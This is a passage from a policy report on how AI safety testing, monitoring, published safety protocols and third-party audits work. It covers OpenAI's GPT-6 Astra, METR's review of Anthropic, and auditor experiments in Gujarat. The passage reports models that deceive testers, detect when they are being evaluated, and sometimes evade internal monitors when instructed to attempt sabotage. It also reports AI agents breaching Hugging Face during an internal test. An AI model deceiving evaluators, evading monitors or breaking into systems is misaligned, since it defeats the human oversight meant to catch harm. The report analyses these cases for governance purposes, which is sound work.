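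This is the strongest evidence so far that behaviour tests can affect a release. OpenAI gave up a finished product and its launch date. The tests also distinguished this model from the closely related GPT-6 Astra, which had passed less than a month before. Testing led to a decision not to deploy, an outcome that the *Blueprint* requires to be possible.

Still, the company set the standard itself and decided that the model had not met it. A rival with the same results could have released its model. The tests also caught a model whose deception was visible. A later model that deceives its testers more skilfully will be caught in fewer lies and may look like an improvement. Because evaluators can't distinguish it from an honest model by counting the lies they catch, they need other evidence, such as the model's internal workings or its behaviour when it has no reason to suspect a test.

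### What monitoring adds

Monitoring a system after release solves one of the problems with testing, because it covers real use at full scale. If a model fails once in 1,000 uses and people use it 100 million times a day, a monitor that recognises only 1% of the failures will still find 1,000 on the first day, while testers who ran 3,000 trials before release might have seen none.

OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever it uses tools. Automated classifiers check its reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop the task. Inside the company, a severe alert goes to staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI warns that the monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when it checks enough activity. At 100 million uses a day, wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 would produce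 100,000 false alarms daily, and staff could become as tired of the alerts as nurses were of Epic's.

Monitoring also depends on what a model reveals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when the company told it to attempt sabotage. Developers can't monitor open models once people run them on their own computers. Detecting a harmful act afterward is also of limited use if the harm is irreversible.

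Incident reports show testers what to look for. OpenAI built its test with tempting infrastructure because of the Hugging Face breach, and other developers can build their own versions from OpenAI's published account. Developers can learn from each other's incidents this way only if companies publish enough detail, which OpenAI did voluntarily.

Repeat tests catch changes in the product and in the methods of attack. OpenAI reruns old attacks on new models to check that earlier defences still work. It also retested Astra after release, using updated versions of its alignment evaluations. Rerunning old tests is worthwhile and takes little effort, but it can't find a new kind of failure.

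### What would narrow the gap

The easiest improvement would be for developers to report, for each important result, the number of trials, the token budget, which safeguards were on and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. Readers could then apply the 3/n rule and tell whether a low score reflected a weak model or a small token budget. AISI already tests models at several budgets and wants evaluators to report how performance changes between them.

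Evaluators could also start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the most important point for preventing harm, because a capable model with bad aims could cause damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face breach makes this hard to dispute. Starting earlier would also give outside evaluators months instead of days to test a model. But they would need secure environments, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, doubts that anyone can build one that reliably contains a system much smarter than its builders.

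Researchers disagree about how to deal with evaluation awareness. Chiodo wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use can't reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators probably need artificial tests to look for dangers nobody has seen yet, and samples of real use to check whether the test results match what the model does outside tests.

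None of this would prove that a system is safe, so developers and regulators also need to decide in advance what to do with an uncertain result. In 2025, for example, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests "could not rule out the possibility" that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, as Machine Herald (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report. The same approach could apply to loss of control, where a clean test is even weaker evidence because the model may detect that it is being tested. This would delay or restrict some models that were in fact safe.

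## Do published safety protocols change what companies do?

AI companies made public promises about safety before any of them had published a protocol. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on subjects such as red-teaming, the security of model weights and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments, so they are a fair test of what public promises achieve without outside checks.

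### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had done what the item required. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

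The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies about 40%. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in the second.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, which is surprising, since a company that offers a reward has good reason to advertise it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the body now called CAISI. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority.

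A score of zero doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish evidence, and a company may withhold details of how it protects its model weights to avoid helping thieves. But at least one company met each of the three items on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

Companies earned some points too easily, because several commitments are so vague that almost any activity counts. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Many companies scored well on watermarking sound and images because they had no models that produced either.

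The study also can't show that the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make future commitments report within six months what they changed as a result. Without such reports, the scores mainly show that large developers publish more evidence of safety work than smaller ones, and that outsiders couldn't tell how much most of the companies had done to keep their promises.

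### What the ratings measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers more than safety, has 100 yes-or-no indicators of what developers disclose about how they build their general-purpose models, what the models can do and how people use them. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

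The fall is partly due to the method, because the researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Still, most companies that appeared in both of the last two editions scored lower in the second. Amazon, Anthropic and Google dropped by 2 to 6 points, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Some companies plainly withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

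The earlier rise came in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to write reports for the index and the companies revealed something new on about 17 indicators each. In 2025 several companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not send a report, and the researchers had to collect the information themselves. Companies disclosed more when asked specific questions, but they did not keep doing so under a voluntary arrangement.

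The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Business-focused companies scored much higher, perhaps because corporate customers ask more questions before they buy. Almost all the developers publish test results, but none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

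Neither study measures whether a safety protocol is any good. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tried to do that in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded twelve companies' protocols against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or say what level of capability would make them pause development.

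The criteria are demanding, and an AI developer could reasonably say that nobody knows how to quantify some of these risks. That objection is weaker against another finding, that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. All twelve companies could read each other's protocols, yet even the strongest had not adopted much of what its rivals were already doing. By the end of 2025, publication had not yet led companies to imitate the best protocol.

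### A pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its first protocol, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company replaced that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and much of the old commitment is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic would still delay a model if it thought it was ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

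Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for the company to stop while competitors kept going. Supporters of compulsory publication want to relieve this competitive pressure. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said the change showed that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Painter also worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment setting off an alarm.

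Publication did not stop Anthropic from dropping the pledge, but it made the company defend the change in public. The same revision also required Anthropic to disclose more, by publishing regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, showing outside reviewers a fuller version. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), one of these reports revealed in August that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded the verdict it had given in its previous report, in February.

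Anthropic corrected its February report, which had been too favourable. Few companies would volunteer such an admission in a press release, but the public had no way of knowing about the problem until then.

### The first year of compulsory publication

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the safety protocols they publish under it. OpenAI wrote a separate document for this purpose, the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic did the same, publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, days before the law took effect.

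An early allegation of a breach depended on how specific the company's promises were. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, *Fortune* reported. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

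OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that it had no sign GPT-5.3-Codex could. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the rule and the rating. The rule was loosely written and OpenAI interpreted it itself, which allowed the company to answer the accusation. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, notes that only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so the Midas Project could not take the dispute to court. The Attorney General may also keep an investigation confidential, which makes official silence hard to interpret.

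OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra cautiously after rating it Critical for hacking, which is better evidence that a protocol can affect a decision. The company had said publicly what that rating would require, so carrying on as usual would have been awkward. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, so the company might have been just as careful without a protocol.

The official record of the first year will show little about whether a particular company kept a particular promise. The state will publish anonymised incident summaries. According to the National Law Review, the Attorney General will also begin to publish anonymised yearly reports based on whistleblowers' disclosures, which should show whether staff are using the new reporting channels.

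### METR and the August risk report

The most detailed check so far of a company's published safety claims, done outside any of these laws, examined how much Anthropic's AI models were speeding up the company's own research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, a developer could move through dangerous levels of capability faster than anyone can test for them.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. A model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects the company's overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause rather than, for example, more computing power (paraphrased in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

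METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and its own research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

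Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) came with an updated threshold for automated research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

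The public statement was therefore consistent with the central estimate. It was still misleading, because a factor of two matters under the policy and a reader would have thought the company was comfortably below it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would have been hard to apply, because Anthropic could point to its central estimate as a reasonable basis for the wording. An Attorney General would also have needed the private version to notice the difference.

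#### What METR found

METR had staff inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access.

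Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly that score rose before and after October 2025, using several methods.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
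|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and stressed how uncertain that was. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still wait weeks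 for the results.

METR published a separate review on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, went further and argued that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Whether it had depends on the baseline, because Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered much. If the company had a slow period before October 2025, doubling that pace would not be enough to meet the threshold.

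#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's account. METR could disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Cotra, readers can't see METR's reasons for thinking that AI was behind most of the acceleration.

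Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern for safety as well as for business, because detailed methods for faster AI research would help every competitor speed up. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The terms still let METR tell readers where the gaps in its report were. METR had to negotiate that right because SB 53's rule on describing redactions, set out in JD Supra's *California SB 53*, applies to a developer's documents and not to an evaluator's own report.

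*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a smaller METR review, relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR could publish much less of the important material, even though it had seen far more.

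Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified the result further, introducing it as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The range from 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks both matter a good deal, but few readers could have judged how much without the evidence.

#### How Anthropic responded

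Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the first week of November, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not relied on observations of current models.

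A reader of the August report alone would have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic's private analysis suggested. Within three months, the company's public position had moved to where an outsider with access had put it. METR's criticism of the August wording may have contributed, and the timing fits, but Anthropic already had all the data, and a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

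Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, then requested the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

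In a letter sent the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. This request is stronger than the first because Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies to publication. A confidential copy would not speed up a rival laboratory unless someone leaked it. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

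Besides revising its filing, Anthropic may have paused the release of a model. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records a question from an MP, David Reed, about "the decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier AI model". The government's answer did not mention the pause. If Anthropic held the model back because it had crossed a threshold the company had published, that would be the clearest case yet of a protocol binding a company. But the exchange does not establish the reason, and a pause caused by something else, such as a technical fault or political pressure, would not be evidence of this.

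### Restaurants and drinking water

Researchers have studied disclosure for longer in other fields, where the best-known success has turned out to be doubtful. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Advocates of disclosure have cited the result ever since.

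Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed the claim that restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). With more complete hospital data, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall once the outbreak passed. They found the same apparent effect when they ran the comparison on neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

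The reanalysis removes the evidence that grades kept people out of hospital, though it doesn't show that grades are useless. The higher inspection scores can't replace that evidence, because they could reflect either cleaner restaurants or inspectors who became more lenient once a bad grade had to go in the window. Higher ratings for AI protocols would be similarly ambiguous, since a company can improve its document much more easily than its safeguards.

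Drinking water is a better example. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of federal limits. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could share it less directly. Bennear and Olmstead estimated that the mailing requirement reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

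Several features of the water reports made this possible, and AI protocols have few of them. A federal limit on lead is the same in every town, so a customer can see at once whether the water passed. AI developers choose their own thresholds, and even Anthropic's factor of two depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. New York's requirement that protocols be detailed could help a little, but two detailed protocols can still be impossible to compare. Common definitions and a common list of test conditions would help more.

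Water customers could also act on the information. Few households can change their water supplier, but towns own many of the suppliers, and residents can complain to their elected officials. Business customers have some of this power over AI developers, which may be why companies that sell mainly to businesses are the most open. The people most exposed to catastrophic misuse of AI are mostly not the developer's customers. They depend on legislators and officials to act for them, but Byrne's committee has so far been unable to get the document it wants to act on.

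Finally, certified laboratories analyse the water samples, and state officials receive the results even when they reflect badly on the supplier. A supplier that mailed out a false report would therefore have contradicted figures the state already held. The corresponding check on Anthropic came from a small nonprofit team that spent eleven weeks at the company by invitation, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the team could publish.

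## Can auditors be independent and competent enough?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. The auditor knows this, and may soften bad news even if the company never asks it to. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial stake in their clients, and California will bar registered auditors from negotiating for a job with a client during an audit, but in both states the client still hires the auditor. The best evidence on whether rules like these are enough comes from factories in western India.

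### An experiment with factory auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires a private firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The system had serious safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

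Few people trusted the reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but collecting and analysing all the required samples at a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in collaboration with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly put 233 into a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

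- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced "back-checks", usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

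Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories in the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported in each group.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, while the back-checks put the true figure at 56%. The gap was widest for airborne particles, where auditors reported 7% of factories as over the limit and the colleges found 59%. Auditors also favoured figures just below the limit, perhaps because these were less likely to attract attention. The table shows how often particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

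| Particle readings just below the limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at factories in the reformed group than at the others. So the improvement came from the terms on which auditors worked, not from the researchers picking more honest firms.

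About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate also depends on a few extremely polluting factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

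The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for readings below 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the main parts of the reform together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work, and back-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time if back-checkers began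 to collude with auditors.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat required auditors to be certified, limited how long they could serve a client and threatened them with expulsion, but they still filed false reports on a large scale. Illinois and California rely mostly on the same kind of rules. AI companies and their auditors may well behave better than Gujarat's factories did, but legislators shouldn't count on the rules alone to ensure that.

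Low prices could be an early warning of weak audits. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the shallowest audit they would recognise costs $300,000 or more. A compliance audit of a short protocol might legitimately cost less, but if developers start buying Illinois audits for $30,000, the auditors are probably not testing much.

The biggest difference is that pollution has an agreed measure. The limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and anyone with the right instrument could repeat a reading at the same chimney. There is no comparable unit for catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and two honest teams can disagree, as OpenAI and Irregular did about Astra's hacking ability. An auditor who wants to please a developer can pick an easier test, stop it early or describe the result favourably, all without inventing a number, and a back-check would struggle to show that any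 of these was dishonest. Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm, because they would earn more by guessing what the checker would conclude.

Back-checks would still work for facts. A second team could check whether a test took place before the release, which version of the model it covered, whether the filters were on and what the score was. The developer would have to keep a copy of the model and the test setup, because the public version may have changed by the time the second team arrives.

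The market for AI evaluation is also small. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions. There are only about five frontier AI developers and not many more organisations that can evaluate them, so a random draw would keep picking the same evaluators. An AI evaluator needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to learn about a client, such as financial auditing.

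Finally, honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was known to punish serious offenders severely. The fines in Illinois would have little effect on a large developer. More independent auditors would give the public better information, but this evidence suggests companies would change their conduct only if someone acted on the findings.

### New York City's hiring audits

The reform in Gujarat did not make more factories submit audits. Depending on the group and the year, 26% to 36% of factories submitted none, usually on the grounds that the requirement didn't apply to them. New York City has had the same problem on a larger scale with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses software to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias, and must publish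 the results and tell applicants about the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers essentially decide for themselves whether theirs do, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law, doesn't use such software, or has decided that its software doesn't count because a manager makes the final decision.

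Employers also have a reason to keep quiet about bad results, because a rejected applicant could use a published audit as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. A company's lawyers may advise that ignoring the law is safer than complying. US regulators have long seen a warning sign when a hiring method selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group, and Consumer Reports notes early research suggesting that many hiring tools fall short of this standard. The 18 published audits are therefore probably more favourable than a full set would be.

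The city did little to find employers that were not complying with the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. An employer avoiding the law would behave this way. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises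 Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

In New York, the auditors' independence hardly mattered because so few audits appeared. The state laws on frontier models largely avoid this problem because they define coverage by revenue and computing power, which leaves little doubt about which companies must comply. The risk is greater for ordinary AI, as when federal agencies used the phrase "principal basis" to exclude systems. A law on hiring or benefits software would work better if it required every employer above a certain size to report which tools it uses, even if it uses none, because a false statement is much easier to punish than a failure to say anything.

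### Who evaluates frontier models

A limited number of small organisations do most of the private evaluation of frontier models. Twelve of them belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for the field. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that the company had chosen four organisations for a pilot in which outsiders work inside it. Two of them, METR and Transluce, are nonprofits. Apollo Research tests models and also offers its own monitoring software. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, raised $50 million from investors in 2025.

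The teams are small for the job. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control during training, in tests and in use inside the company. That is two person-years on one kind of risk, yet more than three times the effort METR put into its review of Anthropic. Transluce's project lasts six weeks.

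#### Access as leverage

Payment is the main source of pressure in the Gujarat study, but many AI evaluators take no money from developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will receive nothing from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and desks. They depend on OpenAI for access instead, and OpenAI controls most of the terms:

- It approves each member of the team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
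- It decides whether to grant requests for more access.
- It sees the report before publication and can ask for the removal of confidential information.
- It does not allow any published results about models that it uses only internally.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons for each of these conditions. A company should know who can read its most sensitive files. But the last condition is a concern because the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, it could tell the board committee that receives the full report, but not the public.

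Transluce also negotiated some protections. It keeps editorial control, can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. These rights let readers see where evidence is missing, but not what that evidence would have shown.

Evaluators also want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce's staff therefore have an incentive to avoid a harsh report on the pilot, whatever their intentions.

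Altman promised the assessors "employee-like" access, but NPR reported that they cannot use OpenAI's internal Slack, and that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the company had picked credible partners and deserved some credit for letting them in when nobody had forced it to, but that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right, and they show the weakness of access by invitation, since the evaluators could not make OpenAI keep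 its promise.

An evaluator that relies on a few helpful insiders can also lose them suddenly. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR did not report that the dismissals were connected to that role.

#### Donors and jobs

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the evaluators are not independent even when developers don't pay them. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Many of the charities are linked to effective altruism, a movement that supports much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the groups Bak-Coleman discusses, previously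 advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked for one of these charities. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in BP and Shell funded the organisations that inspected oil companies.

The comparison is fair about public trust, but the direction of any bias is less obvious than with oil. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if evaluators are lenient with the company. But many of these donors give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator trying to please them might exaggerate the danger. Relying on donors can therefore distort findings in either direction, and readers can't tell by how much.

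*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not jobs they recently left or might soon take. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

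Bak-Coleman found several cases that the checklist missed. METR's team at Anthropic included someone who was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about current employment. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to a report assessing OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new assessors, may be partly owned by OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but would not disqualify the company, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls it.

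These examples show ties, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. METR disclosed the job talks, and its review of Anthropic still contradicted the impression the company had given the public. But an evaluator's good record is a poor substitute for a rule, because a future evaluator might be less scrupulous and readers would have no way of noticing.

#### Too few people with the right skills

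Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would make it harder to find competent evaluators. A commentary in Fortune (2026) that supports the FRONTIER Act acknowledges that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Someone who has trained a large model knows which records to ask for and which explanations to doubt. Barring people who recently worked for a developer from auditing one would make auditors more independent but easier to fool.

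A full audit also needs a mix of skills that no single profession has. Accountants know how to sample records and test whether a committee has real authority, but few could judge whether a model was hiding its abilities. Apollo's staff can do that, but they don't specialise in physical security or corporate governance. Illinois sensibly lets an auditor hire outside experts, and the first auditors will probably be teams of subcontractors. The lead auditor will then have to recognise weak work in fields outside their own.

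### Remedies

#### Assigning and paying auditors

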